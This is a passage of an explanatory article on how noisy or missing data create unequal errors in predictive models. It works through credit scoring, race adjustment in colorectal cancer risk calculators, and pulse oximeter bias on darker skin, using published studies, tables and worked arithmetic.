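| Share of applicants approved | 54.5% | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Refusals that are mistakes | 3.2% | 9.7% | 5.1% |
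| Approvals that are mistakes | 2.7% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

The claim that equal precision would remove about half of the disparity comes from the approval gap, which falls from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. The paper also reports that the gap in mistaken refusals halves. But its table seems to swap the labels of the two kinds of mistake in the simulated results, because the two rates for non-minority applicants change places even though their scores are unchanged. With the labels corrected, as in the table above, the gaps in both kinds of mistake fall by about 70%.

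For low-income applicants, the approval gap hardly changes, falling from 17.8 points to 17.0. This makes sense because their scores were not much noisier in the first place. The claim about halving the approval gap therefore applies only to minority applicants.

Even for minority applicants, the increase in approvals depends heavily on an assumption about competition. Lenders in the model earn no profit on average, so when better scores reduce their losses, they lower the cutoff until they break even again. If the cutoff stayed the same, correcting every mistake would raise the approval rate only from 37.4% to 38.2%, because lenders mistakenly refuse 6.1% of all minority applicants (9.7% of the 62.6% they turn down) and mistakenly approve 5.3% (14.1% of the 37.4% they accept). Almost all of the remaining increase to 45.4% comes from the lower cutoff, so lenders with the power to keep the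 savings as profit might approve few extra people.

The results also depend on the assumptions that true risk and noise have bell-shaped distributions, that the noise in the score is independent of the noise in the lender's other information, and that lenders know how precise each applicant's score is and make full use of this. The model ignores differences in interest rates, and its default rates come from people refinancing existing mortgages, who may differ from first-time buyers. The simulation makes scores equally precise but does not include a way to achieve this, and equal precision may be impossible if some of the gap comes from unstable incomes.

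### Lowering the bar or buying information

A lender could instead accept lower scores from the disadvantaged group. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) studies how to tailor default predictions to lower-income areas. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) compares lowering the threshold for a group ("affirmative action") with collecting more data about its members ("affirmative information").

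Reich starts from a problem that exists even when predictions are equally accurate for both groups. A lender refuses a larger share of creditworthy people (those who would repay) in the group where they are less common, just as the perfectly calibrated model described earlier missed a larger share of positives in the group where they were rarer.

Reich proves that creditworthy people in that group can have at least as good a chance of getting a loan as those in the other group only if their group gets a larger share of the loans than its share of creditworthy people, or if the lender's decisions are more accurate for their group. Removing group membership from the data doesn't solve the problem, because income, debts and assets can reflect the same difference in average risk.

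She then used US survey data to simulate a lender predicting whether people would say they had paid their rent or mortgage and their utility bills in 2016. She grouped people by education. Among those who had studied beyond high school, 93% reported paying, compared with 89% of the others. The basic model used only assets, debts and income from two years earlier. Under affirmative action, the lender lowered the cutoff for the less educated group until creditworthy people had the same chance of a loan in both groups. Under affirmative information, it kept the same cutoff for both groups but used many more survey answers about the less educated group, including answers about food security, family structure and benefits.

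At a fixed cutoff, affirmative action usually helped creditworthy people in the less educated group more than affirmative information did, but a smaller share of the loans were repaid. A profit-maximising lender would respond by raising its cutoffs. Once Reich allowed for this, affirmative action helped creditworthy people in the less educated group only modestly and reduced approvals of creditworthy people in the more educated group. Affirmative information usually raised creditworthy people's chances of approval in the less educated group more than affirmative action did, and left those in the more educated group almost unchanged. When a default cost the lender more than about 45 times what it earned from a good loan, affirmative action made lending unprofitable.

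Affirmative information works less well when the lender approves nearly everyone. More informative data spread the scores out, and when the cutoff is low, this pushes some creditworthy people below it. Reich leaves out the cost of the data, which could easily determine whether a real lender collects them.

The size of the benefit may not carry over to real credit scores either. The extra data reduced the mean squared error for the less educated group from 0.098 to 0.092. But predicting an 89% chance of payment for everyone in that group would also give an error of about 0.098 (0.89 × 0.11), so the basic model was almost no more accurate than giving them all the same prediction. Real credit scores are much more informative, so new data may add less to them.

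US law also makes it hard for a lender to collect extra data only about minority applicants, because it prohibits using race in credit scoring. The lender could instead collect more data about everyone with a thin file, which would help many of the same people.

### Rent, bills and bank records

Rent payments and bank transactions are the new data usually proposed. Blattner and Nelson leave open whether bank records would narrow the accuracy gap, and their result for payday loans shows that extra records don't always help. To narrow the gap, the new data would have to distinguish between people whose existing files look alike, especially people who have never defaulted.

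Household bills are a promising source of data because unpaid ones already affect many young people's files. Bakker and colleagues found that the most common early negative entry is a debt in collection, such as a phone, television, electricity or gas bill. By the age of 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on some payment in the previous four years. Adding the bills that people did pay could help a model distinguish a single missed payment from a regular problem.

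Bank records would also show income and savings. In Bakker and colleagues' data, income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35% of the differences in late payment by race, parental income and home town. They could still help to rank people within a group, and precision depends on that ranking.

More informative scores would not be higher for everyone. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers fell seriously behind in the next four years. Current scores therefore understate the average difference in risk between these groups, and a more accurate score could widen the average gap in scores while identifying more of the creditworthy Black borrowers. When average risk differs between groups, noise alone can cause people with the same score to differ in risk by group. This may not hold for mortgage applicants,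 since Bakker and colleagues note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no such difference among them.

Lenders can also collect the missing data. Blattner suggested to Stanford HAI that banks could lend to some people with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. Lenders would then have real outcomes for people they now refuse, so they would not have to guess from credit cards and car loans. The loans would also add information to the borrowers' files. People with uninformative files are more likely to be refused credit, which leaves them fewer chances to build a better file.

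## Family history in cancer risk prediction

US law stops lenders from using race in credit scores, but doctors use it in some risk calculators, so medical researchers can test whether adding race to a model makes up for poorer data about some patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this for colorectal cancer, using people's answers about whether a parent or sibling had had the disease. Adding race improved the predictions, but missing family histories probably explain only a small part of this.

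### Who reports a family history

The data come from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited people between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centres in twelve southern and nearby states. Zink and colleagues analysed 77,836 participants aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer. About 69% were Black and the rest were white.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
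| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Black participants reported fewer affected relatives than white participants, even though they developed the disease slightly more often. Zink and colleagues infer from this that Black participants' family histories are less reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't adjust for age. Black participants were younger, so their relatives had probably had less time to develop cancer. Black participants also answered "don't know" more often, but this explains very little of the difference. If the extra people who gave that answer had affected relatives as often as white participants reported them, the share of Black participants with an affected relative would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

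Health records support the idea that data quality differs between groups. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the electronic records of 522,105 primary care patients in two health systems, one based in Utah and one in New York.

| Patients whose record contains | Utah: white | Utah: Black | New York: white | New York: Black |
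|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any family history | 70.8% | 54.3% | 69.5% | 64.1% |
| A family history of cancer | 42.8% | 17.3% | 33.8% | 24.4% |

The differences by language were also large. In Utah, 40% of English speakers and 18% of Spanish speakers had a family history of cancer on record. Men had less on record than women in both systems, so gaps like these don't only affect disadvantaged groups.

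These figures show how often the records contain an entry, not how often it is correct. The cancer figures also depend on how many patients have a relative with cancer. The Southern cohort's questionnaire included questions for everyone about each parent and about their brothers and sisters, so doctors' failure to ask can't explain poor answers there. Participants may still not have known their family history, or may have got the details wrong.

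### Adding race to the model

Zink and colleagues fitted two models of ten-year cancer risk. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The group-blind model did not use race. The group-aware model included a term that raised or lowered the predicted risk of all Black participants, and an interaction term that let family history count for more or less among them. Both models treated "don't know" as "no".

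In the group-blind model, a reported family history was estimated to multiply the odds of cancer by 1.26. This figure averages over two groups with very different odds ratios. In separate regressions that controlled only for age, the odds ratio was 1.74 for white participants (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38) and 0.98 for Black participants (0.72 to 1.29). Because the disease is so rare, these odds ratios are almost the same as ratios of risks. The table shows what the two full models imply for people who are otherwise alike, with white people who report no family history as the baseline in each.

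| Relative odds of cancer | Group-blind model | Group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no family history reported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no family history reported | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The group-blind model predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among white participants. The group-aware model was better calibrated for both.

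Adding race to the model barely improved how well it ranked people. The AUC, the measure of ranking that Blattner and Nelson used for credit scores, rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants, a tiny but statistically significant increase, and from 0.612 to 0.613 among white participants, which was not significant. The improvement is small because the race term raises every Black participant's odds by the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged. The interaction between race and family history can reorder them, but it affects only the 5.9% who reported a family history. Both models are also weak predictors, with AUCs not far above 0.5, which is no better than chance.

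The choice of model matters much more for who gets flagged. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk under the group-blind model and 74.4% under the group-aware model. Given their share of the cohort, this means the group-blind model flagged about 48% of Black participants and 55% of white participants, while the group-aware model flagged about 54% and 41%.

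### What underreporting can explain

Zink and colleagues attribute the weak association among Black participants largely to underreporting, where people who have an affected relative are recorded as having none. The arithmetic makes underreporting implausible as the main explanation.

Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have a family history, which doubles their risk from 1% to 2%. The data record only 40 of the 100 and contain no false positives. Those 40 still have a 2% risk. The other 960 consist of 60 people with a hidden family history and 900 without one, so their average risk is 1.06%. The recorded risk ratio is 2 / 1.06, or about 1.88. Even if the data missed nearly all of the 100, the ratio would fall only to about 1.82.

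Underreporting does so little because it moves a few high-risk people into a very large group, where they hardly change the average. False positives do far more damage, because they put low-risk people into a small group. With R for the true risk ratio:

recorded risk ratio = (1 + v × (R − 1)) / (1 + h × (R − 1))

Here v is the share of reported family histories that are true, and h is the share of people with no reported family history who really have one. Throughout the table, the true ratio is 2 and 10% of people truly have a family history.

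| True histories recorded | False positive rate | People reporting a history | Recorded risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10.0% | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0% | 4.0% | 1.88 |
| 40% | 2% | 5.8% | 1.59 |
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 1.08 |

The last three rows all produce roughly the share of Black participants who reported a family history. The ratio is near 1 only if people with an affected relative are hardly more likely to report one than people without one.

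The assumptions in this example favour the underreporting explanation. A team including Khoury found that 5% of respondents to a national US survey reported a parent, sibling or child with colorectal cancer, so 10% allows for many unreported cases. A true ratio of 2 is also realistic. *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer* (Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues, 2017) cites a pooled estimate of 2.24 from 59 studies for people with one affected close relative.

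Underreporting can't explain the general race term either. In the example, hidden family histories raise the average risk of people with no reported history by about 6%, and could raise it by at most 10%. In the group-aware model, Black participants with no reported history had 38% higher odds. Most of that difference must have other causes, and Zink and colleagues mention differences in screening, access to care and environment. Yet the race term is probably the main reason the model flags more Black participants, since it applies to all of them. The model therefore increases the Black share of the high-risk group mostly by correcting for differences in average risk, and only to a small extent by correcting for poor family history data.

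Underreporting can still seriously harm the people it affects. The 60 people with hidden family histories have a 2% risk, but a model would put them at about 1.06%. Adding race raises the predicted risk for everyone in their group but doesn't identify them. They may also miss early screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends that screening generally start at 45. Beebe-Dimmer and colleagues describe American Cancer Society advice that people with an affected close relative should have colonoscopies from age 40 or earlier.

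### Chance, false reports or a weaker link

*Race Corrections in Clinical Models* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2023), an early draft of the study, repeats the analysis with other definitions of the outcome and of family history. The table compares some of these results with the published one. The last column is the interaction, which is the odds ratio for Black participants divided by the odds ratio for white participants, after controlling for the other features. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

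| Version | Black odds ratio | White odds ratio | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within ten years (published) | 0.98 (0.72–1.29) | 1.74 (1.25–2.38) | 0.56 (0.37–0.87) |
| Cancer at any time in the study | 1.09 (0.84–1.38) | 1.75 (1.30–2.31) | 0.62 (0.42–0.90) |
| Cancers in state registries only | 1.16 (0.89–1.53) | 1.72 (1.20–2.41) | 0.65 (0.42–1.03) |
| "Don't know" counted as "yes" | 1.16 (0.98–1.37) | 1.69 (1.31–2.15) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

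In the worked example, recording 40% of Black participants' family histories and all of white participants' would give an interaction of 0.94 (1.88 / 2). The published interval excludes 0.94. The interval for registry cancers includes it, but also includes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

The checks make it fairly likely that the association is weaker in this cohort. The result also held when Zink and colleagues controlled for education, income and insurance. But none of the checks compares reported family history with relatives' actual diagnoses, so they can't show that underreporting is the cause. The relevant sample is also small, as the published percentages imply that only about 40 to 50 people in each racial group both reported a family history and developed cancer within ten years.

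False positives may be part of the explanation. *Adaptation and pilot implementation of a hereditary cancer risk-assessment tool* compared 339 patients' reports with the family histories that genetic counsellors took. Of these patients, 39 reported a parent, sibling or child with ovarian cancer, but the counsellors documented only 19 such cases, so at least 20 of the reports were unconfirmed. *Colorectal cancer ascertainment through cancer registries, hospital episode statistics, and self-reporting* found that only 69% of British women's postal reports that they had had colorectal cancer themselves were correct, and that some women had mistaken a benign polyp for cancer. Neither result shows that Black Americans make more of these mistakes than white Americans.

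Family history might also truly matter less, in relative terms, when other causes of cancer are more common. Suppose an affected relative adds one percentage point of risk in both groups. If the risk without an affected relative is 1% in one group and 1.4% in the other, having one multiplies the risk by 2 in the first group and by about 1.7 in the second, even with perfect data in both.

The study by Beebe-Dimmer and colleagues is evidence that the link between family history and cancer is not always weak among Black people. They followed 75,999 women from the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study of older women. A family history of colorectal cancer raised the rate of the disease by 80% among Black women (hazard ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.93) and by 31% among white women (1.31, 1.11 to 1.55). The estimate for Black women is imprecise because it rests on only 98 cancers,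 and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

This result could support Zink and colleagues' view that data quality matters. Among women who didn't develop cancer, 14% of Black women and 15% of white women reported an affected relative, a much smaller gap than in the Southern cohort. The participants were mostly well educated, and the researchers excluded anyone whose family history was missing. Family history may predict cancer well among Black people who know it well. To find out, researchers would need to check a sample of answers from each group against relatives' medical records or cancer registries.

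### Equal noise and a group-aware model

A race term can also appear when no group has worse data. In the example from Khani and Liang described earlier, the two groups' true values average 1 and 4 and their features are equally noisy, yet a group-blind model makes larger errors for the group with the higher average. The table compares that model with one that also uses group membership.

| | Lower group | Higher group |
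|---|---|---|
| Group-blind: average prediction | 0.27 too high | 0.55 too low |
| Group-blind: mean squared error | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Group-aware: average prediction | correct | correct |
| Group-aware: mean squared error | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The group-aware model adds 1.8 to the prediction for anyone in the higher group. This removes the average error in each group and cuts each group's squared error by over 40%. The higher group's squared error is still larger, because true values vary more within that group and the model pulls its predictions towards the group's average. The gap between the two squared errors shrinks from 0.26 to 0.18, but the higher group's is now 53% larger than the lower group's, up from 41%.

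Despite the improvement, the group-aware model gives different predictions on average to people who have the same true value but belong to different groups. It gives the noisy feature a slope of only 0.4, compared with 0.73 in the group-blind model, and relies on group membership instead. For people with a true value of 2.5, its predictions average 1.6 in the lower group and 3.4 in the higher one, whereas the group-blind model would give both groups the same prediction on average. Repeated measurements of the feature could reduce the gap in the group-aware model's predictions.

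The group term can also become outdated. If the two groups' true averages become equal, the group-blind model's average errors become equal immediately, while the group-aware model keeps adding 1.8 for one group. When Khani and Liang simulated retraining on one batch of old data and a growing number of new batches, the unfairness shrank roughly in proportion to the share of old data. A cancer model fitted to people recruited in the 2000s could have the same problem if racial differences in screening have changed since then.

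The 38% higher odds for Black participants are therefore not evidence that their data are worse. Features that are equally noisy in both groups would produce such a difference whenever their true averages differ between the groups. The interaction between race and family history is more relevant evidence of unequal data quality, although a real difference in the effect of family history would produce the same interaction.

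### When missing information looks like a "no"

In family history data, a relative whose cancer was never recorded looks the same as a healthy relative, so random noise is a poor description of the errors. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) extends the work on noise to such features, where a recorded zero may be a real zero or a missing value.

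In their main example, the disadvantaged group has the more complete data, contrary to the usual assumption. US government agencies can see the medical claims of people on public insurance but not those of people with private insurance, so a privately insured parent's mental health treatment is recorded as zero. If a child welfare screening model counts such treatment as a sign of risk, it will rate poorer families as riskier partly because the agency has fuller records on them. Better-off families benefit from the gaps in their records because they are less likely to be flagged.

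Akpinar and colleagues proved that underreporting a feature weakens its coefficient, even when the rate of underreporting is the same in both groups, and shifts weight to correlated features. They then tested the effect on selection by replacing some true values with zeros for one group at a time. In California census data on income, erasing some values for education or working hours lowered the share of that group that the model placed among the highest earners. Erasing prior convictions in data on criminal defendants had a similar effect. In theory, the group with more missing values can also be selected too often if the underreported feature and those correlated with it push the prediction in opposite directions.

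Their tests of remedies show why finding the true coefficients isn't enough. A model trained only on defendants with at least one recorded conviction recovered the correct weight for prior convictions. But when making predictions, it also gave that full weight to records that falsely showed none, which widened the gap between groups. The model trained on the flawed data had partly compensated by relying on other features. Dropping the flawed feature caused a different problem. A model without working hours selected too many women, because women in the data worked about 35 hours a week on average, compared with 40 for men.

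A better option is to replace each recorded zero with the average true value among people whose record shows zero, calculated separately for each group if necessary. In the family history example, 60 of the 960 people with a recorded "no" have an affected relative, so the model would use 0.06 instead of 0. To do this, the researcher must know the rate of underreporting. Akpinar and colleagues offer a way to estimate that rate from the same data, but their approach assumes that underreporting is random within each group. Their methods had only some success in reducing the disparities.

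### Arguments over using race

The case for race adjustment is strongest when being flagged benefits the patient and the outcome is measured well. In the colorectal cancer model, removing race would make predictions too low for Black patients and could reduce the number offered screening. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson stress in another draft of their paper, *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities* (2023), that the argument doesn't treat race as biological. Race can be informative because it is associated with unequal care and unequal records.

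*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) makes the best-known case against race adjustment. Zink and colleagues cite it for the concern that adjustments can move Black patients into lower risk categories and so reduce their access to care. They accept that some existing adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs. But their result shows that an adjustment can also move Black patients into higher risk categories and so increase their access, which means each calculator needs to be tested separately.

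A less familiar objection is that the adjustment treats everyone in a group as if their data were equally poor. The group-aware model gives a Black patient who can document a parent's colorectal cancer almost the same predicted risk as a similar Black patient with no family history. Strong applicants face the same problem when an employer discounts a noisy test. The model could instead use direct information about the quality of each answer, such as which relatives the patient knows about and whether a medical record confirms the diagnosis.

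Keeping "don't know" as a separate answer might help. In a group-blind model from the early draft by Zink and colleagues, people who didn't know their family history had 26% higher odds of cancer than people who answered "no" (95% confidence interval 4% to 53%). Feng, Calmon and Wang warn in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* that filling in missing values before training a model can worsen discrimination.

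Race adjustment is most dangerous when the label is biased. Suppose that 2% of Black patients and 1.5% of white patients develop a cancer, but the records miss 40% of the Black patients' cases and 10% of the white patients'. The recorded rates are then 1.2% and 1.35%. A group-aware model trained on these records would predict lower risk for Black patients, who would then get less screening. The model would still look well calibrated when tested against the same records. A group-blind model can't learn this error directly from race, though it could still pick up some of it through features correlated with race.

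Zink and colleagues acknowledge this danger. In their cohort, the recorded cancer rate was higher among Black participants, so if the data missed more cancers in this group, the adjustment is probably too small. They also got similar results with different sources of cancer diagnoses, but these could all miss people who never got tested. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, propose criteria for deciding when a substitute label is biased. Applying them requires assumptions about how the true and recorded outcomes are related.

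Race data can also be missing or late. In Chavez-Yenter and colleagues' study, about 12% of the Utah patients and 13% of the New York patients had no race on record or had declined to give it. *Bias Delayed* (2025) found that delays in reporting race distort estimates of health disparities, and that standard methods of filling in the missing values do little to help. The same gaps would affect a model that requires a patient's race.

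The debate was still open at the end of 2025. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 690 tools on MDCalc, a website where doctors look up risk calculators. Only 13 (1.9%) used race or ethnicity, and 1.4% used family history. Developers have removed race from some well-known calculators, including those for kidney function and for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Yet Obra and colleagues cite the result on colorectal cancer and accept that race, used carefully, may correct for unequal data. If a tool performs worse for one group, they suggest that its developers weigh adding race against redesigning the model.

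Collecting better family histories would avoid much of this dispute, and Zink and colleagues recommend doing so, either alongside adjusting for race or instead of it. They did not test whether flagging more Black patients would lead to more screening, which also depends on whether those patients can get a colonoscopy.

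## Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Zink and colleagues could not check people's family histories against their relatives' diagnoses. Pulse oximeters are easier to check, because a blood test gives the true value. These small clips shine light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that carries oxygen. They tend to give higher readings for people with darker skin, which can hide dangerously low oxygen. There is strong evidence for this bias, but mixed evidence that the readings are also noisier.

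### How an oximeter turns light into a reading

An oximeter sends red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, which briefly dims the light. For each colour, the device divides the size of this dip by the average amount of light that gets through, and then it compares the two colours:

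R = (change in red / average red) / (change in infrared / average infrared)

reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

Manufacturers choose the constants C₁ and C₂ by comparing R with blood tests in volunteers.

Dividing by the average should remove the effect of skin colour. If melanin, the skin's dark pigment, blocks half of the red light, the dip and the average both halve, and R stays the same. But most oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The red light that gets through therefore has a longer average wavelength, and haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of it. This lowers R and raises the reading. The effect is larger at low saturations because more of the haemoglobin has no oxygen.

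In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) imitated melanin with a nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs more light at shorter wavelengths. The polish shifted the centre wavelength of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. On artificial fingers filled with human blood, an ordinary oximeter read falsely high through the polish when saturation was low. A prototype using lasers, which emit almost a single wavelength, gave the same readings with and without the polish.

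Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) write in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that manufacturers have usually calibrated oximeters on groups in which about 85% of people have light skin. They argue that recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would only shift the error to people with light skin, because a device with one pair of calibration constants can't suit every skin tone. Constants that suited dark skin would produce readings that are too low for light skin.

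### What EXAKT found

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five cheap fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. Their EXAKT study included 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units. Staff put up to two of the devices on a patient's fingers, wrote down the readings and immediately took blood from an artery. This produced 11,018 device readings, each paired with a blood result.

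Many earlier studies used race as a substitute for skin tone, or compared skin with a colour chart. EXAKT measured the colour of the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. The researchers converted the colour into an angle that is higher for lighter skin and compared a typical light-skinned patient (46°) with a typical dark-skinned one (−44°).

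At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for dark skin, depending on the device. But total error showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. All five devices read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. The upward shift for dark skin therefore made readings more accurate when saturation was high and less accurate when it was low and the patient needed help.

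The shift had a large effect on missed cases. The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues counted a false negative when the reading was above 94% but the true saturation was 92% or lower. Across the five devices, the false negative rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. On each device, the rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher for dark skin, or 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. False alarms were less common for dark skin.

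The choice of device mattered at least as much as skin tone. The worst device missed low oxygen more often in light-skinned patients (26.9%) than the best device did in dark-skinned patients (7.6%).

These rates may not apply exactly to people at home. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the bias worse, and only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower. The study also didn't test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

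### Why a small shift has a large effect

Most patients with slightly low oxygen have readings close to the threshold, so raising every reading by a point puts many of them above it. In the made-up example below, a device reads half a point too low on light skin and half a point too high on dark skin. In both groups, the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
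|---|---|---|
| Average error | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total error (ARMS) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Reading above 94% when the true value is 92% | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Reading of 94% or lower when the true value is 96% | 22.7% | 10.6% |

The device misses low oxygen more than twice as often in dark-skinned patients, yet its total error is the same in both groups. Manufacturers measure total error by accuracy root mean square, or ARMS:

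ARMS = √(bias² + noise variance)

Squaring the bias removes its direction, so reading half a point too high counts the same as reading half a point too low. Noise also tends to make up most of the sum, so with a noise standard deviation of 2, increasing the bias from 0 to 1 point raises ARMS only from 2.0 to 2.2. Averaging over all saturations hides even more of the bias, because the shift for dark skin reduces the error at high saturations and increases it at low ones.

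The rates of missed cases and false alarms help to distinguish bias from noise. In the example, bias increases missed cases and reduces false alarms, whereas more noise would increase both. If the device had no bias but its noise had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 2, both rates would rise from 16% to 25%. In EXAKT, the rates moved in opposite directions, as expected with bias.

Bias may also distort diagnoses that depend on changes in oxygen levels. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research in which, among breathing events already identified from airflow, oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer in Black participants than in white ones. Sleep clinics usually look for a fall in oxygen of a few points. Pigment raises low readings more than high ones, so the fall looks smaller than it is, whereas a constant bias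 would leave it unchanged. A model trained on the resulting severity scores would learn from biased labels.

### How much of the gap is bias and how much is noise

Benner and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately, using averages that Parr and colleagues pooled from hospital studies published between 2021 and 2023. The average error was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80 respectively.

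Doctors worry most about patients whose true saturation is below 88% while the oximeter shows a reassuring number. If the errors have a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of this at a given reading is:

chance = 1 − Φ((reading − 88 − bias) / standard deviation of the noise)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations from the mean. At a reading of 94%, the 88% limit is 1.08 standard deviations below a Black patient's expected true value and 1.46 below a white patient's. The chance that the true value is below 88% is therefore 14% for the Black patient and 7% for the white patient.

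The formula also shows what would happen if white patients had only one of the two disadvantages. The second row of the table below gives them Black patients' bias but leaves their noise unchanged, and the third row does the reverse.

| Chance that true saturation is below 88% | Reading 92% | Reading 94% | Reading 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 17.4% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| White patients with the larger bias only | 22.7% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
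| White patients with the larger noise only | 21.3% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| Black patients | 26.3% | 14.0% | 2.4% |

At a reading of 94%, the larger bias adds about 3 points and the larger noise about 3.6, so each accounts for roughly half of the gap. Bias matters more at 92%. Noise matters more at 98% because a true value ten points below the reading requires a very large error, and a wider spread makes such errors much more common.

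The formula assumes that errors are distributed in the same way at every reading, so it leaves out the shrinkage towards the average that the employer used in the hiring model. Since most patients have normal oxygen, the formula may overstate the risk in both groups. The comparison between groups seems more reliable. Across all readings, the oximeter model predicts that Black patients are 2.1 times as likely as white patients to have hidden low oxygen, and Parr and colleagues found a ratio of 1.84 in actual patients.

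### Why the two datasets disagree about noise

In the pooled hospital data, readings were noisier for Black patients. In EXAKT, total error was mostly noise and did not consistently increase with darker skin. The results differ partly because the researchers defined noise differently. EXAKT's estimate is the scatter that remains after accounting for the device, skin tone, true saturation and haemoglobin level. The pooled standard deviation includes all variation in error within a racial group, including differences in bias between devices and between people with different skin tones.

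Differences in skin tone are unlikely to explain all the extra noise. The variance for Black patients is higher by 4.48² − 3.80², or 5.6, which is what an additional, independent source of error with a standard deviation of 2.4 points would add. In EXAKT, the entire difference between typical dark and light skin was at most 1.5 points.

Timing is another possible cause. EXAKT's staff took blood immediately after each reading, whereas studies of hospital records often pair a blood sample with a reading taken some minutes earlier or later. The patient's oxygen level can change in between, and that change then appears in the data as device error. This would add more noise for Black patients only if their oxygen levels were less stable or their measurements were further apart, which is possible but unproven.

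Pologe and colleagues avoided the delay in a laboratory experiment. They gradually lowered the blood oxygen of nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin, and drew blood at each step. The table shows the average error and the scatter around the fitted line, in percentage points, for two commercial LED oximeters and for the laser prototypes.

| | Masimo (LED) | Medtronic (LED) | Laser |
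|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, light skin | 2.27 | 1.03 | −0.01 |
| Average error, dark skin | 3.07 | 3.25 | 0.26 |
| Scatter, light skin | 2.38 | 2.11 | 2.08 |
| Scatter, dark skin | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.59 |

Both LED devices had more bias but slightly less scatter on dark skin. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference in noise, but the scatter is far below the 3.8 and 4.5 points in the hospital data, which suggests that much of the hospital noise has little to do with pigment.

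Pigment might still add some noise. Benner and colleagues point out that melanin is unevenly distributed, so a small movement of the sensor changes how much melanin the light passes through. In their earlier experiments, repeated measurements of R varied more in people with darker skin.

EXAKT also provides weak evidence that readings are less informative for patients with darker skin. The AUC for detecting low oxygen tended to be lower for these patients, meaning the readings were worse at ranking patients with low oxygen below those without it. Noise would cause this, but so would an upward bias that grows as oxygen falls, because it moves low readings closer to normal ones.

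### Lasers, corrections and repeated readings

Lasers address the cause of the bias directly. In the laboratory experiment, the difference in average error between dark and light skin was 0.8 and 2.2 points for the LED devices and 0.3 for the laser prototypes. The result is promising but needs a larger independent test. Four of the five researchers worked for the company that owns the prototypes, and US regulators had not approved the device for clinical use at the time of publication.

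Benner and colleagues predict that single-wavelength light would reduce hidden low oxygen by 83% among Black patients and 65% among white patients. They drew a straight line through the two racial groups' average melanin levels and errors and extended it to skin with no melanin, which gives a bias of −0.27 and a noise standard deviation of 3.1. They therefore assume that melanin causes all the extra noise in Black patients' readings. If single-wavelength light removed only the bias, the chance of hidden low oxygen at a reading of 94% would fall to 8.1% for Black patients and 4.9% for white patients.

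Software could instead correct the readings from ordinary LEDs. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* tests this approach in computer simulations of light passing through tissue. Medtronic has US clearance for a processor it designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, according to the company's own description in 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*.

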